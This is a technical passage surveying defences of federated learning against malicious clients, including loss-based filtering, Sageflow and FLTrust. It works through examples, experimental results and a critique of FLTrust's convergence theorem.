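The method always produces two groups unless all the losses are equal, so it rejects at least one client even when every client is honest. With losses of 0.30, 0.31, 0.33, 0.36 and 0.40, it would reject the last two clients. An extreme loss can also pull the centre of the high-loss group so far up that a moderately harmful model ends up in the low-loss group. With losses of 0.30, 0.32, 0.35, 0.9 and 50, the server rejects only the last client. The server could reduce this risk by also rejecting any model whose loss is higher than that of the current shared model, as BANT does.

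The paper supports the method with a short argument for the case in which the server keeps only the model with the lowest loss. Let $f$ be the true loss, $f_S$ the loss on the server's data and $\delta$ the largest difference between them for any model. If $H$ clients are honest and client $i$ sends the model $x_i$, the new shared model satisfies

$$f(x_{\text{new}}) \le f_S(x_{\text{new}}) + \delta \le \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} f_S(x_i) + \delta \le \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} f(x_i) + 2\delta$$

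The middle step holds because the lowest loss can't exceed the average of the honest clients' losses. The bound doesn't depend on the malicious clients' losses, so one honest client is enough. If the server averages several models, the same reasoning works only if there are at least as many honest clients as models averaged, and 2-means doesn't guarantee this.

The paper also states that $\delta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/M_S$, where $M_S$ is the number of trusted examples. The random error of an average normally shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M_S}$, so 100 times as much data would reduce it tenfold, not a hundredfold.

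The experiments ran for 50 rounds with ten clients holding IID data, five of which were malicious from round 15 onward. The table gives the average percentage accuracy after the attacks began.

| Rule | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, flipped labels | MNIST, reversed updates | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, flipped labels | CIFAR-10, reversed updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.43 | 36.71 | 9.77 | 67.31 | 31.78 | 1.94 |
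| Median | 98.44 | 41.25 | 9.98 | 66.37 | 33.22 | 2.34 |
| Multi-Krum | 98.48 | 49.82 | 98.26 | 66.64 | 65.06 | 65.46 |
| Loss-based clustering | 98.53 | 98.41 | 98.41 | 67.03 | 64.90 | 65.48 |

Under attack, clustering stayed within about two points of its accuracy without an attack. Multi-Krum was within half a point of clustering in seven of the nine attack tests, which also covered random noise and Fashion-MNIST, but it failed against flipped labels on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Multi-Krum also had the advantage of being given the number of malicious clients, which was five, although its guarantee doesn't cover that many.

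The server held thousands of trusted images and the clients' data were alike, so an honest model was unlikely to have a high loss. FedGreed's results on Fashion-MNIST suggest that the losses of honest and malicious models could overlap when the clients' data are strongly skewed. A later section covers methods that deal with this by scoring each client relative to the others in the round.

*Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) proposes a different way to avoid $c$. The server rejects updates that significantly raise its loss or fail to improve it, and it also trains on its own data. This training can still improve the model when the combined update makes little progress. According to the paper, adding the server as an honest learner can in practice restore an honest majority even if most clients are malicious. The method works only if the server's data resemble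 those of the honest clients.

### Weighting by loss instead of removing

A server can also keep every update and give less weight to those with a high loss. Park, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Sageflow*, combine such weights with a separate filter. The weight of client $k$ is proportional to

$$\frac{|D_k|}{F_{\text{pub}}(w_k)^{s}}$$

where $|D_k|$ is the size of its dataset, $F_{\text{pub}}(w_k)$ is the loss of its model on the server's data and $s$ controls how strongly a high loss counts. With $s = 0$, the result is FedAvg.

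Suppose ten clients hold equally large datasets. The eight honest clients' models each have a loss of 0.5, and the two malicious clients' models each have a loss of 5. Under FedAvg, the malicious clients have 20% of the total weight. With $s = 1$, they have 2.4%, and with $s = 5$ almost none. A large $s$ also magnifies small differences in loss between honest clients. At $s = 5$, a model with a loss of 0.5 gets 2.5 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.6.

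Park and colleagues prove a convergence bound in which each malicious client adds its weight times the amount by which its loss exceeds the best possible loss. Under FedAvg, this amount has no limit, because a client's weight stays the same however high its loss becomes. With $s = 1$, a model with ten times the loss gets about a tenth of the weight, so the product hardly grows. In the example, each malicious client adds at most about 0.06, whether its loss is 5 or 50. The proof, like the one for FLTrust, assumes a loss with a single bowl-shaped minimum.

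Loss weighting alone fails when a malicious model guesses almost at random. With ten classes, such a model has a loss of about 2.3. An honest client that holds examples of only two digits may produce a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.001 on the other eight, for a loss of about 5.5. The malicious model would then get the larger weight.

Sageflow therefore first removes models with high entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the classes:

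$$E = -\sum_{q} P_q \ln P_q$$

Here $P_q$ is the probability that the model gives to class $q$, and the server averages $E$ over its examples. Random guessing among ten classes gives an entropy of 2.3. The honest specialist is confident even when it is wrong, so its entropy is low. Park and colleagues set the threshold at 1 for most tests. Models trained on flipped labels are as confident as honest ones, so entropy doesn't expose them, but their high loss gives them little weight.

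Park and colleagues tested Sageflow with 100 clients, each holding data from only two classes. The server selected 20 clients per round, four of them malicious, and held 2% of the training data, which is 1,000 images for CIFAR-10. For the backdoor test, they split the data differently and selected ten clients per round, including one malicious client whose update was much larger than an honest one. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 as percentages. The loss threshold is a version of Zeno+ that rejects models whose loss is too far above that of the previous shared model. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the clients' models.

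| Rule | Accuracy, near-random models | Accuracy, flipped labels | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 10.00 | 58.02 | 98.07 |
| Loss threshold | 10.00 | 57.88 | 3.07 |
| Geometric median | 16.43 | 65.02 | 86.86 |
| Sageflow | 65.47 | 64.46 | 2.14 |

The loss threshold stopped the backdoor because the oversized update greatly increased the loss. When the attackers did not enlarge their updates, Sageflow slowed the backdoor but did not prevent it.

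A server can run Sageflow without knowing the number of malicious clients, but it must choose two other settings, $s$ and an entropy threshold. Park and colleagues used $s = 1$ and a threshold of 1 against untargeted attacks, and $s = 5$ and a threshold of 2 against backdoors. When they compared values of $s$ under flipped labels, those between 1 and 2 worked about equally well. A server that doesn't know which attack to expect would have to choose one pair of settings for all of them.

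The amount of server data also matters. On Fashion-MNIST, Sageflow's protection weakened when the server had 0.03% of the training data (about 18 images) but held up with 1% (600 images) or more. By comparison, Fang and colleagues gave ERR and LFR 100 images.

Park and colleagues also compared Sageflow with FLTrust in a test that combined near-random malicious models with late updates. Both methods reached about 86.5% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST when the server's data were balanced. On CIFAR-10, Sageflow reached 66.48%, but FLTrust reached only 10%, the same as random guessing.

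## Weighting updates by agreement with a server update: FLTrust

Scoring updates by loss requires the server to run at least one model per client on its validation data. In each round of FLTrust, the server instead does one short training run on its root dataset, as a client would, and weights each client update by how closely its direction matches that of the server's update. Cao and colleagues presented the method at NDSS, a network security conference, in February 2021.

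Zeno++ also compares directions, but only to accept or reject one update at a time. FLTrust uses the cosine similarity as a weight when it averages many clients' updates, so an update that agrees only slightly with the server's still contributes a little.

### An earlier test based on distance

In 2018, Cao and Lai, in *Robust Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, proposed comparing each client's gradient with one that the server computes itself. (This is Xinyang Cao; it was Xiaoyu Cao who worked on FLTrust.) The server computes a gradient $v$ on a small clean dataset and accepts a client's gradient $u$ if

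$$\|u - v\| \le \xi\|v\|$$

where $\xi$ is a constant. It then averages the accepted gradients together with $v$. AFLGuard later applied the same test to updates that arrive one at a time.

If $\xi$ is below 1, the test limits direction and length together. An accepted gradient has a cosine similarity with $v$ of at least $\sqrt{1-\xi^2}$ and a length between $1-\xi$ and $1+\xi$ times that of $v$. Cao and Lai first used $\xi = 0.975$, which allows a cosine similarity as low as 0.22. The journal version, *Distributed Gradient Descent Algorithm Robust to an Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, uses 0.267, which requires at least 0.96.

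They tested that value on a linear regression with 20 parameters and 100 clients. The server held 1,000 clean examples, as many as each client. When 90 clients sent the reverse of their true gradients, the model still converged and did better than one trained only on the server's examples. With 60 such clients, it reached a loss of 1.9 in 140 rounds, while the model trained only on the server's examples took 300, so the server benefited from the honest clients without knowing which ones they were.

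Cao and Lai also trained a classifier to tell threes from fives in MNIST, with 200 images on the server and 30 of 50 clients malicious. Krum and a rule based on the geometric median failed, while their method and Zeno stayed accurate. Their method beat Zeno when Zeno kept five updates per round, and did about as well as Zeno when it kept 20, the number of honest clients.

Choosing $\xi$ is difficult. Honest gradients agree closely in a 20-parameter model with 1,000 examples per client, but in the neural network used to test Zeno++, they agreed so little with the server's gradient that a server with $\xi = 0.267$ would have rejected nearly all of them. *ByGARS* (2020), which weights clients by reputation scores computed from a small server dataset, relies on a similar expectation. It argues that two gradients from small batches of similar data will probably be at a small angle to each other.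 FLTrust needs less agreement, because it works as long as honest clients agree with the server more than malicious ones do.

### The algorithm

Each round of FLTrust has five steps:

1. The server sends the current model $w$ to all clients, or to a random selection. Each client trains on its own data and returns its update $g_i$.
2. The server trains a copy of $w$ on the root dataset, with the same number of steps, batch size and learning rate as the clients. The change in the parameters is the server update $g_0$.
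3. It gives each client a trust score, the cosine similarity between the two updates with negative values set to zero: $TS_i = \max(0, \cos(g_i, g_0))$.
4. It rescales each client update to the length of the server update: $\bar g_i = \frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\, g_i$.
5. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their scores, and moves the model from $w$ to $w + \alpha g$, where $\alpha$ is the server's step size and

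$$g = \frac{\sum_i TS_i\, \bar g_i}{\sum_i TS_i}$$

The score depends on an update's direction, and rescaling removes differences in length, so an attacker cannot gain influence by sending a longer update. Claiming a larger dataset does not help either, because FLTrust ignores the dataset sizes that FedAvg uses as weights. An honest client with 10,000 examples therefore counts no more than one with 100 if their scores are equal.

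Rescaling also lengthens short updates. Cao and colleagues argue that this reduces the relative influence of malicious clients, because short updates are more likely to come from honest ones.

FLTrust uses the server update only to set the reference direction and the length for client updates. Leaving it out of the average keeps the small root dataset from pulling the model towards its 100 examples.

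FLTrust adds no work for the clients. In each round, the server trains once on the root dataset, then computes a dot product and a length for each client's update. Krum computes the distance between every pair of client updates, which is 4,950 distances for 100 clients.

### A worked example

In this example, the model has two parameters and the server update is $g_0 = (2, 0)$, which has length 2. Two clients are honest and one is malicious.

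| Client | Update | Length | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (1.6, 1.2) | 2 | 0.8 | (1.6, 1.2) |
| Honest | (3, −4) | 5 | 0.6 | (1.2, −1.6) |
| Malicious | (−20, 0) | 20 | 0 | (−2, 0) |

The scores add up to 1.4. The combined update is

$$g = \frac{0.8 \times (1.6, 1.2) + 0.6 \times (1.2, -1.6)}{1.4} = (1.43, 0)$$

An unweighted average of the original updates would be (−5.13, −0.93), which moves the model in the wrong direction.

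On the same three clients, the first honest update is 1.26 away from the server update, or 0.63 times the server update's length, and the second is 2.06 times that length away. With $\xi = 0.975$, Cao and Lai's test would accept only the first. With $\xi = 0.267$, it would reject all three clients, and the server would use its own update alone. FLTrust shortens the second honest client's update and keeps it.

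### When every trust score is zero

If no client has a positive score, the formula divides zero by zero, and Cao and colleagues don't say what the server should do. This case should be rare when many clients take part. If each honest update were equally likely to point slightly along or slightly against the server update, all the scores would be zero about once in 1,000 rounds with ten clients and once in eight rounds with three.

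If every client's trust score is zero, the server can keep the current model for that round or apply its own update, as Cao and Lai's rule does when it rejects every client. Keeping the model is the safer default, because a server that repeatedly applies its own update is in effect training on the root dataset alone, which gives a much worse model. Adding a tiny constant to the denominator also keeps the model unchanged, because the numerator is zero. The server should record these rounds, since several in a row suggest a problem with the root dataset or the clients.

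Very small scores can also cause problems, because only the ratios between scores affect the result. If one client scores 0.001 and all the others score zero, that client alone determines the update, which still has the full length of $g_0$. The server can prevent this by skipping any round in which the total score falls below a minimum.

Cosine similarity is undefined for an update that contains only zeros, so a client that sends one should get a score of zero. If the server update contains only zeros, the server has no reference and should skip the round.

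### What the rule ensures in a single round

The combined update can never be longer than the server update, because it is an average of vectors of that length. It also always points at least partly in the same direction. Each accepted update has length $\|g_0\|$ and cosine similarity $TS_i$ with $g_0$, so the part of $g$ that lies along $g_0$ has length

$$\|g_0\|\, \frac{\sum_i TS_i^2}{\sum_i TS_i}$$

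This is positive whenever any client has a positive score. In the example it is 2 × (0.64 + 0.36) / 1.4 = 1.43.

If the clients and the server each take one training step, $g_0$ points in the direction that reduces the loss on the server's batch fastest. A small enough step along $g$ therefore lowers the loss on that batch, whatever the malicious clients send.

The loss on other data can still rise, and the combined update may agree only slightly with $g_0$. If every accepted update had a cosine similarity of 0.1 with $g_0$, the combined update's component along $g_0$ would be only a tenth as long as $g_0$, and the clients would determine the rest. FLTrust therefore prevents the combined update from pointing against $g_0$, but it leaves the clients a great deal of freedom in models with many parameters.

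### Results on six datasets

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust with 100 root examples and 20% malicious clients. They used MNIST twice, once with IID data and once with $q = 0.5$. Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the tissue images also had $q = 0.5$, while the motion recordings were already divided by person. The untargeted attacks were label flipping, the two attacks that Fang and colleagues designed against Krum and the trimmed mean, and a new attack against FLTrust itself. In the backdoor attack, malicious clients sent greatly enlarged updates.

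The table gives the test error rate and the backdoor's attack success rate. "Worst" is the highest error under any of the four untargeted attacks. The rivals are Krum, the trimmed mean and the median. For each dataset, the table shows the rival with the lowest "Worst" error.

| Dataset | FedAvg, no attack | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, worst | Best rival, worst | Backdoor success, FedAvg | Backdoor success, FLTrust |
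|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| MNIST, $q = 0.5$ | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Motion recordings | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Tissue images | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Under untargeted attacks, FLTrust's error was at most 0.04 higher than FedAvg's error without an attack. When neither was attacked, FLTrust's error was 0 to 0.02 higher. The backdoor succeeded on at most 3% of the chosen inputs. The rival methods did much worse, even though Cao and colleagues gave Krum and the trimmed mean the exact number of malicious clients, which FLTrust didn't need.

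FLTrust's advantage over the other methods is less clear for backdoors. On both versions of MNIST and on the tissue images, the median also kept the backdoor's success rate at 1%. FLTrust's advantage was largest on CIFAR-10, where the backdoor succeeded on 96% of the chosen inputs under both the median and the trimmed mean. Krum limited this to 7%, but had a test error of 44%.

Cao and colleagues say FLTrust has good accuracy without an attack because it considers all the updates, while the other rules leave some out. That is only partly true, since FLTrust gives no weight to updates with a negative cosine similarity to the server update. The error rates don't show how many honest updates it discards this way.

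FLTrust kept working as the number of clients rose from 50 to 400, with 20% of them malicious throughout. On MNIST with $q = 0.5$, its training error also fell as fast per round as that of FedAvg without an attack, so clients did not have to send more updates.

In all of these experiments, every client took part in every round and trained for only one step before reporting, which gives up FedAvg's reduction in communication. When clients with different data take many steps, their updates drift further apart, and their cosine similarity with the server update may fall. The server update was also noisier than the size of the root dataset suggests, because the server took one step per round on a random batch of 32 of the 100 root examples, or 64 on CIFAR-10.

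### What each part of the rule contributes

Cao and colleagues removed or changed one part of FLTrust at a time and repeated the tests on MNIST with $q = 0.5$. The table gives the test error rate.

| Version | No attack | Flipped labels | Backdoor attack | Attack designed against FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server trains alone | 0.21 | – | – | – |
| Server update in the average, with score 1 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
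| Negative scores kept | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| No rescaling | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Only long updates rescaled | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| FLTrust | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The server needs its clients even when a fifth of them are malicious, since training alone gives about four times FLTrust's error.

Setting negative scores to zero is essential. Without this step the error was 0.28 even with no attack, which is worse than training on the server's data alone. Cao and colleagues say that an update pointing away from the server update would still harm the average. The more specific problem seems to be that negative scores reduce the sum of the scores, which divides the combined update. In the worked example, the malicious client would score −1, which turns its rescaled update around to (2, 0). That update is harmless, but the sum of the scores falls from 1.4 to 0.4,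 so the combined update becomes (10, 0), five times as long as the server update. With a second malicious client like the first, the sum would be −0.6 and the combined update (−10, 0), which is too long and points the wrong way. Honest clients with unlike data can also have negative scores, which probably explains the high error without an attack.

Rescaling matters most against the backdoor attack. Suppose a third client in the example sends (30, 40) instead of (−20, 0). Its score is 0.6, the same as that of the second honest client. Without rescaling, the combined update would be (10.54, 11.28), almost all of it from that one client, compared with (1.36, 0.48) with rescaling. In the experiment without rescaling, the backdoor attack ruined the model but mostly failed to plant the backdoor, with an error of 0.94 and an attack success rate of only 0.08.

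Lengthening short updates helps much less. The version that shortened long updates but left short ones alone had errors of 0.06 throughout, compared with 0.05 or 0.06 for FLTrust. Cao and colleagues take this as evidence that full rescaling is necessary, but a gap of 0.01 could come from random differences between training runs. A server operator who worries about amplifying the noise in tiny updates can leave them short with little increase in error.

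Including the server update raised the error from 0.05 to 0.07 with no attack. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the root dataset. The server's update also gets a score of 1, the highest possible, so it outweighs that of any client. But this doesn't explain why the attack designed against FLTrust raised the error to 0.94 with the server update included, since adding a clean update should dilute the malicious ones. These results suggest that an extra trusted participant doesn't always help, although Cao and Lai's method includes the server's gradient in every round and did well in their simpler tests.

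### Attacks designed against FLTrust

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust against an attacker that knows the defence. The attacker could see the server update as well as the clients' data and updates, and all the malicious clients cooperated. A real attacker would know less, because the root dataset and the server update never leave the server.

With 20% malicious clients, this attack raised FLTrust's error by at most 0.03 compared with no attack. On all six datasets, the error was the same to two decimal places as under the older attack on the trimmed mean. FLTrust may leave an attacker little to gain, or the search for a better attack may have barely improved on the older one. The results can't distinguish between these explanations. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist, so the most damage possible could be higher than these figures.

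FLTrust has no fixed limit on the number of malicious clients, but their influence grows with their number. Suppose each honest client scores 0.4 and each malicious one 0.05. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, they have 3% of the total weight, but if 90 are malicious, they have 53%.

Cao and colleagues give two figures for the share of malicious clients that FLTrust can withstand on MNIST with $q = 0.5$. When they compare it with other rules, they write that FLTrust's error stays close to that of clean FedAvg with up to 90% malicious clients, including under the attack designed against it. When they compare all six datasets under that attack, they put the figure at "over 40%". For the other datasets, they report over 60% for IID MNIST, up to 60% for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, over 40% for the tissue images and up to 40% for the motion recordings.

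The two claims are compatible only because 90% is over 40%. If the non-IID version withstood 90%, it would be odd to describe it as "over 40%" in the same sentence that gives "over 60%" for the easier IID version. The paper's abstract also claims only 40% to 60%. Both claims support 40% under the strongest attack in the paper, so an operator should plan with that figure and treat 90% as unconfirmed.

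The rival rules withstood far fewer than 40% malicious clients. Under the attack designed against Krum, Krum's error reached 0.90 with 10% malicious clients. The trimmed mean and the median had errors above 0.85 at 40%.

### The convergence theorem

The section on getting clean data gave only the final part of FLTrust's guarantee. In full, it states that for any number of malicious clients, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the model $w^t$ after $t$ rounds satisfies

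$$\|w^t - w^*\| \le (1-\rho)^t\,\|w^0 - w^*\| + \frac{12\alpha\Delta_1}{\rho}$$

$$\rho = 1 - \left(\sqrt{1 - \frac{\mu^2}{4L^2}} + 24\alpha\Delta_2 + 2\alpha L\right)$$

Here $w^*$ is the best possible model. $\Delta_1$ is the sampling error described in the discussion of root dataset size, and $\Delta_2$ is a similar quantity that also shrinks as the root dataset grows. The constants $\mu$ and $L$ are the lower and upper limits on how sharply the loss curves.

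Besides the bowl-shaped loss and the matching root data mentioned earlier, the theorem assumes the following:

- All clients' data come from the same distribution.
- Gradients computed from random examples rarely stray far from their average, and they change smoothly as the model changes.
- Clients take one training step per round, and the model's parameters stay within a bounded region.

No experiment meets all of these conditions, because only IID MNIST gives every client the same distribution, and the model trained on it was a neural network.

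There is a more basic problem. The bound is useful only if $1 - \rho$ is below 1, because the first term then shrinks from round to round. The theorem doesn't give a value for $\alpha$, but the square root comes from a lemma in the appendix that sets $\alpha = \mu/(2L^2)$. At that value, $2\alpha L$ equals $\mu/L$, so

$$1 - \rho = \sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{\mu}{L}\right)^2} + \frac{\mu}{L} + 24\alpha\Delta_2$$

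The square root falls short of 1 by at most $\frac{1}{4}(\mu/L)^2$, which is less than the $\mu/L$ added to it. The sum therefore exceeds 1 for every loss the theorem covers, even when the root dataset is perfect and $\Delta_2$ is zero. With $\mu/L = 0.1$, it is 1.099. The first term then grows by almost 10% per round, and after 100 rounds it is about 12,000 times the starting distance.

A different step size doesn't help. For a general $\alpha$, the lemma's calculation gives $\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2L^2 - \alpha\mu}$ in place of the square root above. Since $\mu \le L$, this is at least $1 - \alpha L$, and adding $2\alpha L$ gives at least $1 + \alpha L$. No positive step size brings the total below 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee. It therefore doesn't show how much root data FLTrust needs, because the limit proportional to $\Delta_1/\rho$ never applies.

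The trouble starts with how much error the proof allows in each round. It first shows that

$$\|g - \nabla F(w)\| \le 3\,\|g_0 - \nabla F(w)\| + 2\,\|\nabla F(w)\|$$

where $\nabla F(w)$ is the true gradient and, for this proof, the updates are gradients too. Even if the server update is exactly right, this allows an error twice as long as the true gradient, which is enough to reverse it. FLTrust does better than that, because its combined update can't point against the server update. But a sharper proof could not rescue the claim for any number of malicious clients. If no client is honest, every accepted update may agree with the server update only barely, and the model may then make almost no progress even with a perfect reference.

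Cao and Lai prove a bound of the same form, with their threshold $\xi$ in place of the 2. Because they can choose $\xi$, their bound can hold, provided $\xi$ is less than half of $\mu/L$ and there is enough clean data. Their own linear regression doesn't meet the condition on $\xi$. Its loss curves 100 times as sharply in one direction as in another, so $\xi$ would have to be below 0.005, but they used 0.267.

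Cao and Lai also acknowledge that their bound is no better than the one for training on the server's data alone, because it has to cover the case in which every client is malicious and contributes nothing useful. If the server knows an upper limit on the number of malicious clients, it can keep only the gradients closest to its own, up to the number of clients that must be honest. They prove a tighter bound for this version. In their tests, it did better than the original against random gradients, some of which passed the original's distance test. It did worse against reversed gradients, which the distance test already caught, because it also dropped honest clients.

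*High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* combines the server's clean data with the clients' gradients. The server finds the directions in which the clients' gradients vary most and estimates the gradient along them from its own data. It estimates the rest from the clients' gradients, which leave less room for manipulation in the remaining directions. The paper reports that this works significantly better than using either source alone. The method targets an error that grows with the number of model parameters and also appears in FLTrust's bound.

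## What happens when the server's data differ from the clients' data

FLTrust, Zeno and the other defences described so far score client updates using examples held by the server. In most of the experiments, those examples came from the same pool as the clients' data, so the two differed only by chance. A real server can't rely on such a match. It can't check for one because it never sees the clients' data, so it doesn't know, for example, how common each class is among them.

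### How a mismatch changes the scores

FLTrust trains the model on the server's root dataset, which produces an update that improves the model's answers on those examples. Clients whose updates point in a similar direction get high trust scores. An update that mainly improves answers on other kinds of examples gets a low score, even if it is useful.

Suppose a model has two parameters. The first mostly affects classes that the root dataset covers, and the second mostly affects a class that it lacks. The server update is (2, 0). An honest client with many examples of the missing class sends (−0.5, 3), which greatly improves the model on that class and slightly worsens it on the others. This update's cosine similarity with the server update is −0.16, so the server ignores it. A malicious client sends (1, −3), which makes the model worse on the missing class. This update gets a trust score of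 0.32 because it has a small component in the server's direction.

The table compares this server with one whose root dataset includes the missing class and whose update is therefore (1.5, 1.5).

| Client | Update | Trust score, class missing | Trust score, class included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, common classes | (2, 0.5) | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Honest, missing class | (−0.5, 3) | 0 | 0.58 |
| Malicious | (1, −3) | 0.32 | 0 |

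When the class is missing, the combined update is (1.62, −0.10), which makes the model slightly worse on that class even though two of the three clients are honest. When the class is included, the combined update is (1.09, 1.15), and the malicious client has no influence.

A mismatch can also slow training. If the root dataset covers only part of the task, the model may soon fit that dataset well. The server update then shrinks, and the rescaled client updates shrink with it, even if the model could still learn a lot from the clients' data.

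### Four kinds of mismatch

The server's data can differ from the clients' in several ways:

- The class shares may differ. For example, ones might make up 60% of the server's handwritten digits and 10% of the clients'.
- The server may have no examples of a class, such as a disease that no patient in its sample had.
- Examples of the same class may look different, for instance because the server's images come from another type of scanner.
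- The labels may follow different rules. Two hospitals may draw the line between harmless and suspicious tissue in different places.

Cao and colleagues tested the first kind in detail. Their most extreme setting also tests the second, because it leaves only one class in the root dataset.

In two experiments described earlier, the server's data differed from the clients' data. In the doodle experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis, the clients held harder drawings than the server, and honest clients still had clearly positive trust scores. In the experiment by Molodtsov and colleagues, the server's heart recordings came from outside the five hospitals that acted as clients. Both experiments compared defences or attacks rather than matched and mismatched server data, so they don't show how much harm the mismatch did.

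The label-flipping attacks give indirect evidence about the effect of different labelling rules. If an honest client labels borderline cases differently from the server, its update resembles that of a client that flipped those labels deliberately. The scores measure only agreement with the server's data, so they can't distinguish a different convention from an attack. If the server's labels follow the less common convention, most honest clients will lose influence.

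### One over-represented class

To simulate skewed class shares, Cao and colleagues drew a chosen fraction of the 100 root examples from class 1 and the rest at random from the other classes. They call this fraction the bias probability. In a task with ten equally common classes, a bias probability of 0.1 gives a representative root dataset. The representative value is 0.17 for the six-class motion recordings and 0.125 for the eight-class tissue images. At 0.6 in a ten-class task, the root dataset has 60 examples of class 1 and, on average, between four and five of each other class.

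The other settings were the same as in the main FLTrust experiments, with 20% malicious clients. Each table cell shows the test error rate without an attack, then the highest test error rate under any of the four untargeted attacks.

| Dataset | Representative | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.05 / 0.89 | 0.05 / 0.90 | 0.34 / 0.90 |
| MNIST, $q = 0.5$ | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.90 |
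| Fashion-MNIST | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.12 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.16 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.18 / 0.27 | 0.21 / 0.68 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| Motion recordings | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.09 | 0.07 / 0.48 | 0.48 / 0.48 |
| Tissue images | 0.10 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.13 / 0.89 | 0.13 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.89 |

At a bias probability of 0.2, which the table omits, no error was more than 0.01 higher than with representative data. At 0.4, the worst error rose by at most 0.07. At 0.6, an attack could ruin the model on three of the six datasets and seriously damage it on CIFAR-10. At 0.8, attacks succeeded on all six, although the error without an attack was still 0.16 or less on five of them.

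On CIFAR-10, the error without an attack was 0.18 at bias probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, 0.21 at 0.6 and 0.90 at 0.8. Under the attack designed against FLTrust, it was 0.20, 0.27, 0.68 and 0.90 at the same probabilities. At a bias probability of 0.6, the error was 0.24 with flipped labels, 0.33 under the attack designed against Krum and 0.63 under the one designed against the trimmed mean.

Cao and colleagues conclude that FLTrust works well if the root data do not diverge too much from the clients' data. In their figures, the limit is between 0.4 and 0.6 for most datasets, but they tested no values in between. They also always over-represented class 1, the digit one in MNIST and trousers in Fashion-MNIST. Both are easy to tell apart from the other classes, so the limit may differ if a harder class dominates.

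A badly skewed root dataset can be worse than none. With a bias probability of 0.4, FLTrust had a lower worst error on all six datasets than the best rival without server data, as listed in the section on FLTrust. At 0.6, its worst error was higher than the rival's on IID MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and the tissue images, and at 0.8 it was higher on all six.

A low backdoor success rate means little where the skew had already ruined the model. On CIFAR-10 at a bias probability of 0.8, the attack success rate was 0.00, but the test error was 0.90. The success rate was at most 0.06 everywhere except on the motion recordings at a bias probability of 1.0, where it was 0.34. The 0.34 may be a side effect of the skew. The attacker's chosen label was "walking upstairs", which is class 1 if the numbering starts at zero, so the model may have favoured that label because the root dataset did.

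### Why IID clients fared worse on MNIST

The two versions of MNIST differ only in how the experimenters divided the training data among the clients, but a skewed root dataset affected them very differently. The table gives the test error rate at bias probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8.

| Attack | IID, 0.6 | $q = 0.5$, 0.6 | IID, 0.8 | $q = 0.5$, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
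| Flipped labels | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| Designed against Krum | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Designed against trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Designed against FLTrust | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

At 0.6, the attack designed against Krum raised the error to 0.89 with IID clients but only to 0.12 with non-IID clients. This is surprising because non-IID data usually make defence harder.

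The clients' class mixes are a likely explanation. With $q = 0.5$, ten of the 100 clients hold data in which about half of the images are of the digit 1. Their data resemble a root dataset with 60% ones, so the honest clients among them should have high trust scores and limit the influence of the malicious clients. With IID data, only about a tenth of each client's images are ones, so no honest client's data resemble the root dataset.

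This would also explain why the non-IID version had a higher error without an attack. If the highest scores go to clients with too many ones, the model learns the other digits less well. This explanation is a conjecture, since no individual trust scores were reported. The effect also doesn't always protect the non-IID version, which failed under the same attack at 0.8.

A model that answered "one" every time would also have an error of 0.89, because about 11% of MNIST's test images are ones. The attack may therefore have pushed the model towards the answer that the root dataset favoured, a change that comparison with the server's update would be unlikely to catch.

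### Why protection usually fails before accuracy

On most of the datasets, bias probabilities that left the model with almost no defence against attacks barely changed its error when there was no attack. This is probably because only the ratios between the trust scores matter.

Suppose 80 honest clients each score 0.4 when the server's root dataset is representative and 0.1 when it is skewed. If nobody attacks, the combined update is the same in both cases, because every client still has an equal share of the weight. The scores from the skewed dataset contain much less information about who is honest, but the server only needs that information if someone attacks.

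In the section on FLTrust, 20 malicious clients with scores of 0.05 had only 3% of the weight. If 20 malicious clients join here and the skew raises their scores to 0.2, because the server update no longer points in the direction that the honest clients share, they have a third of the weight.

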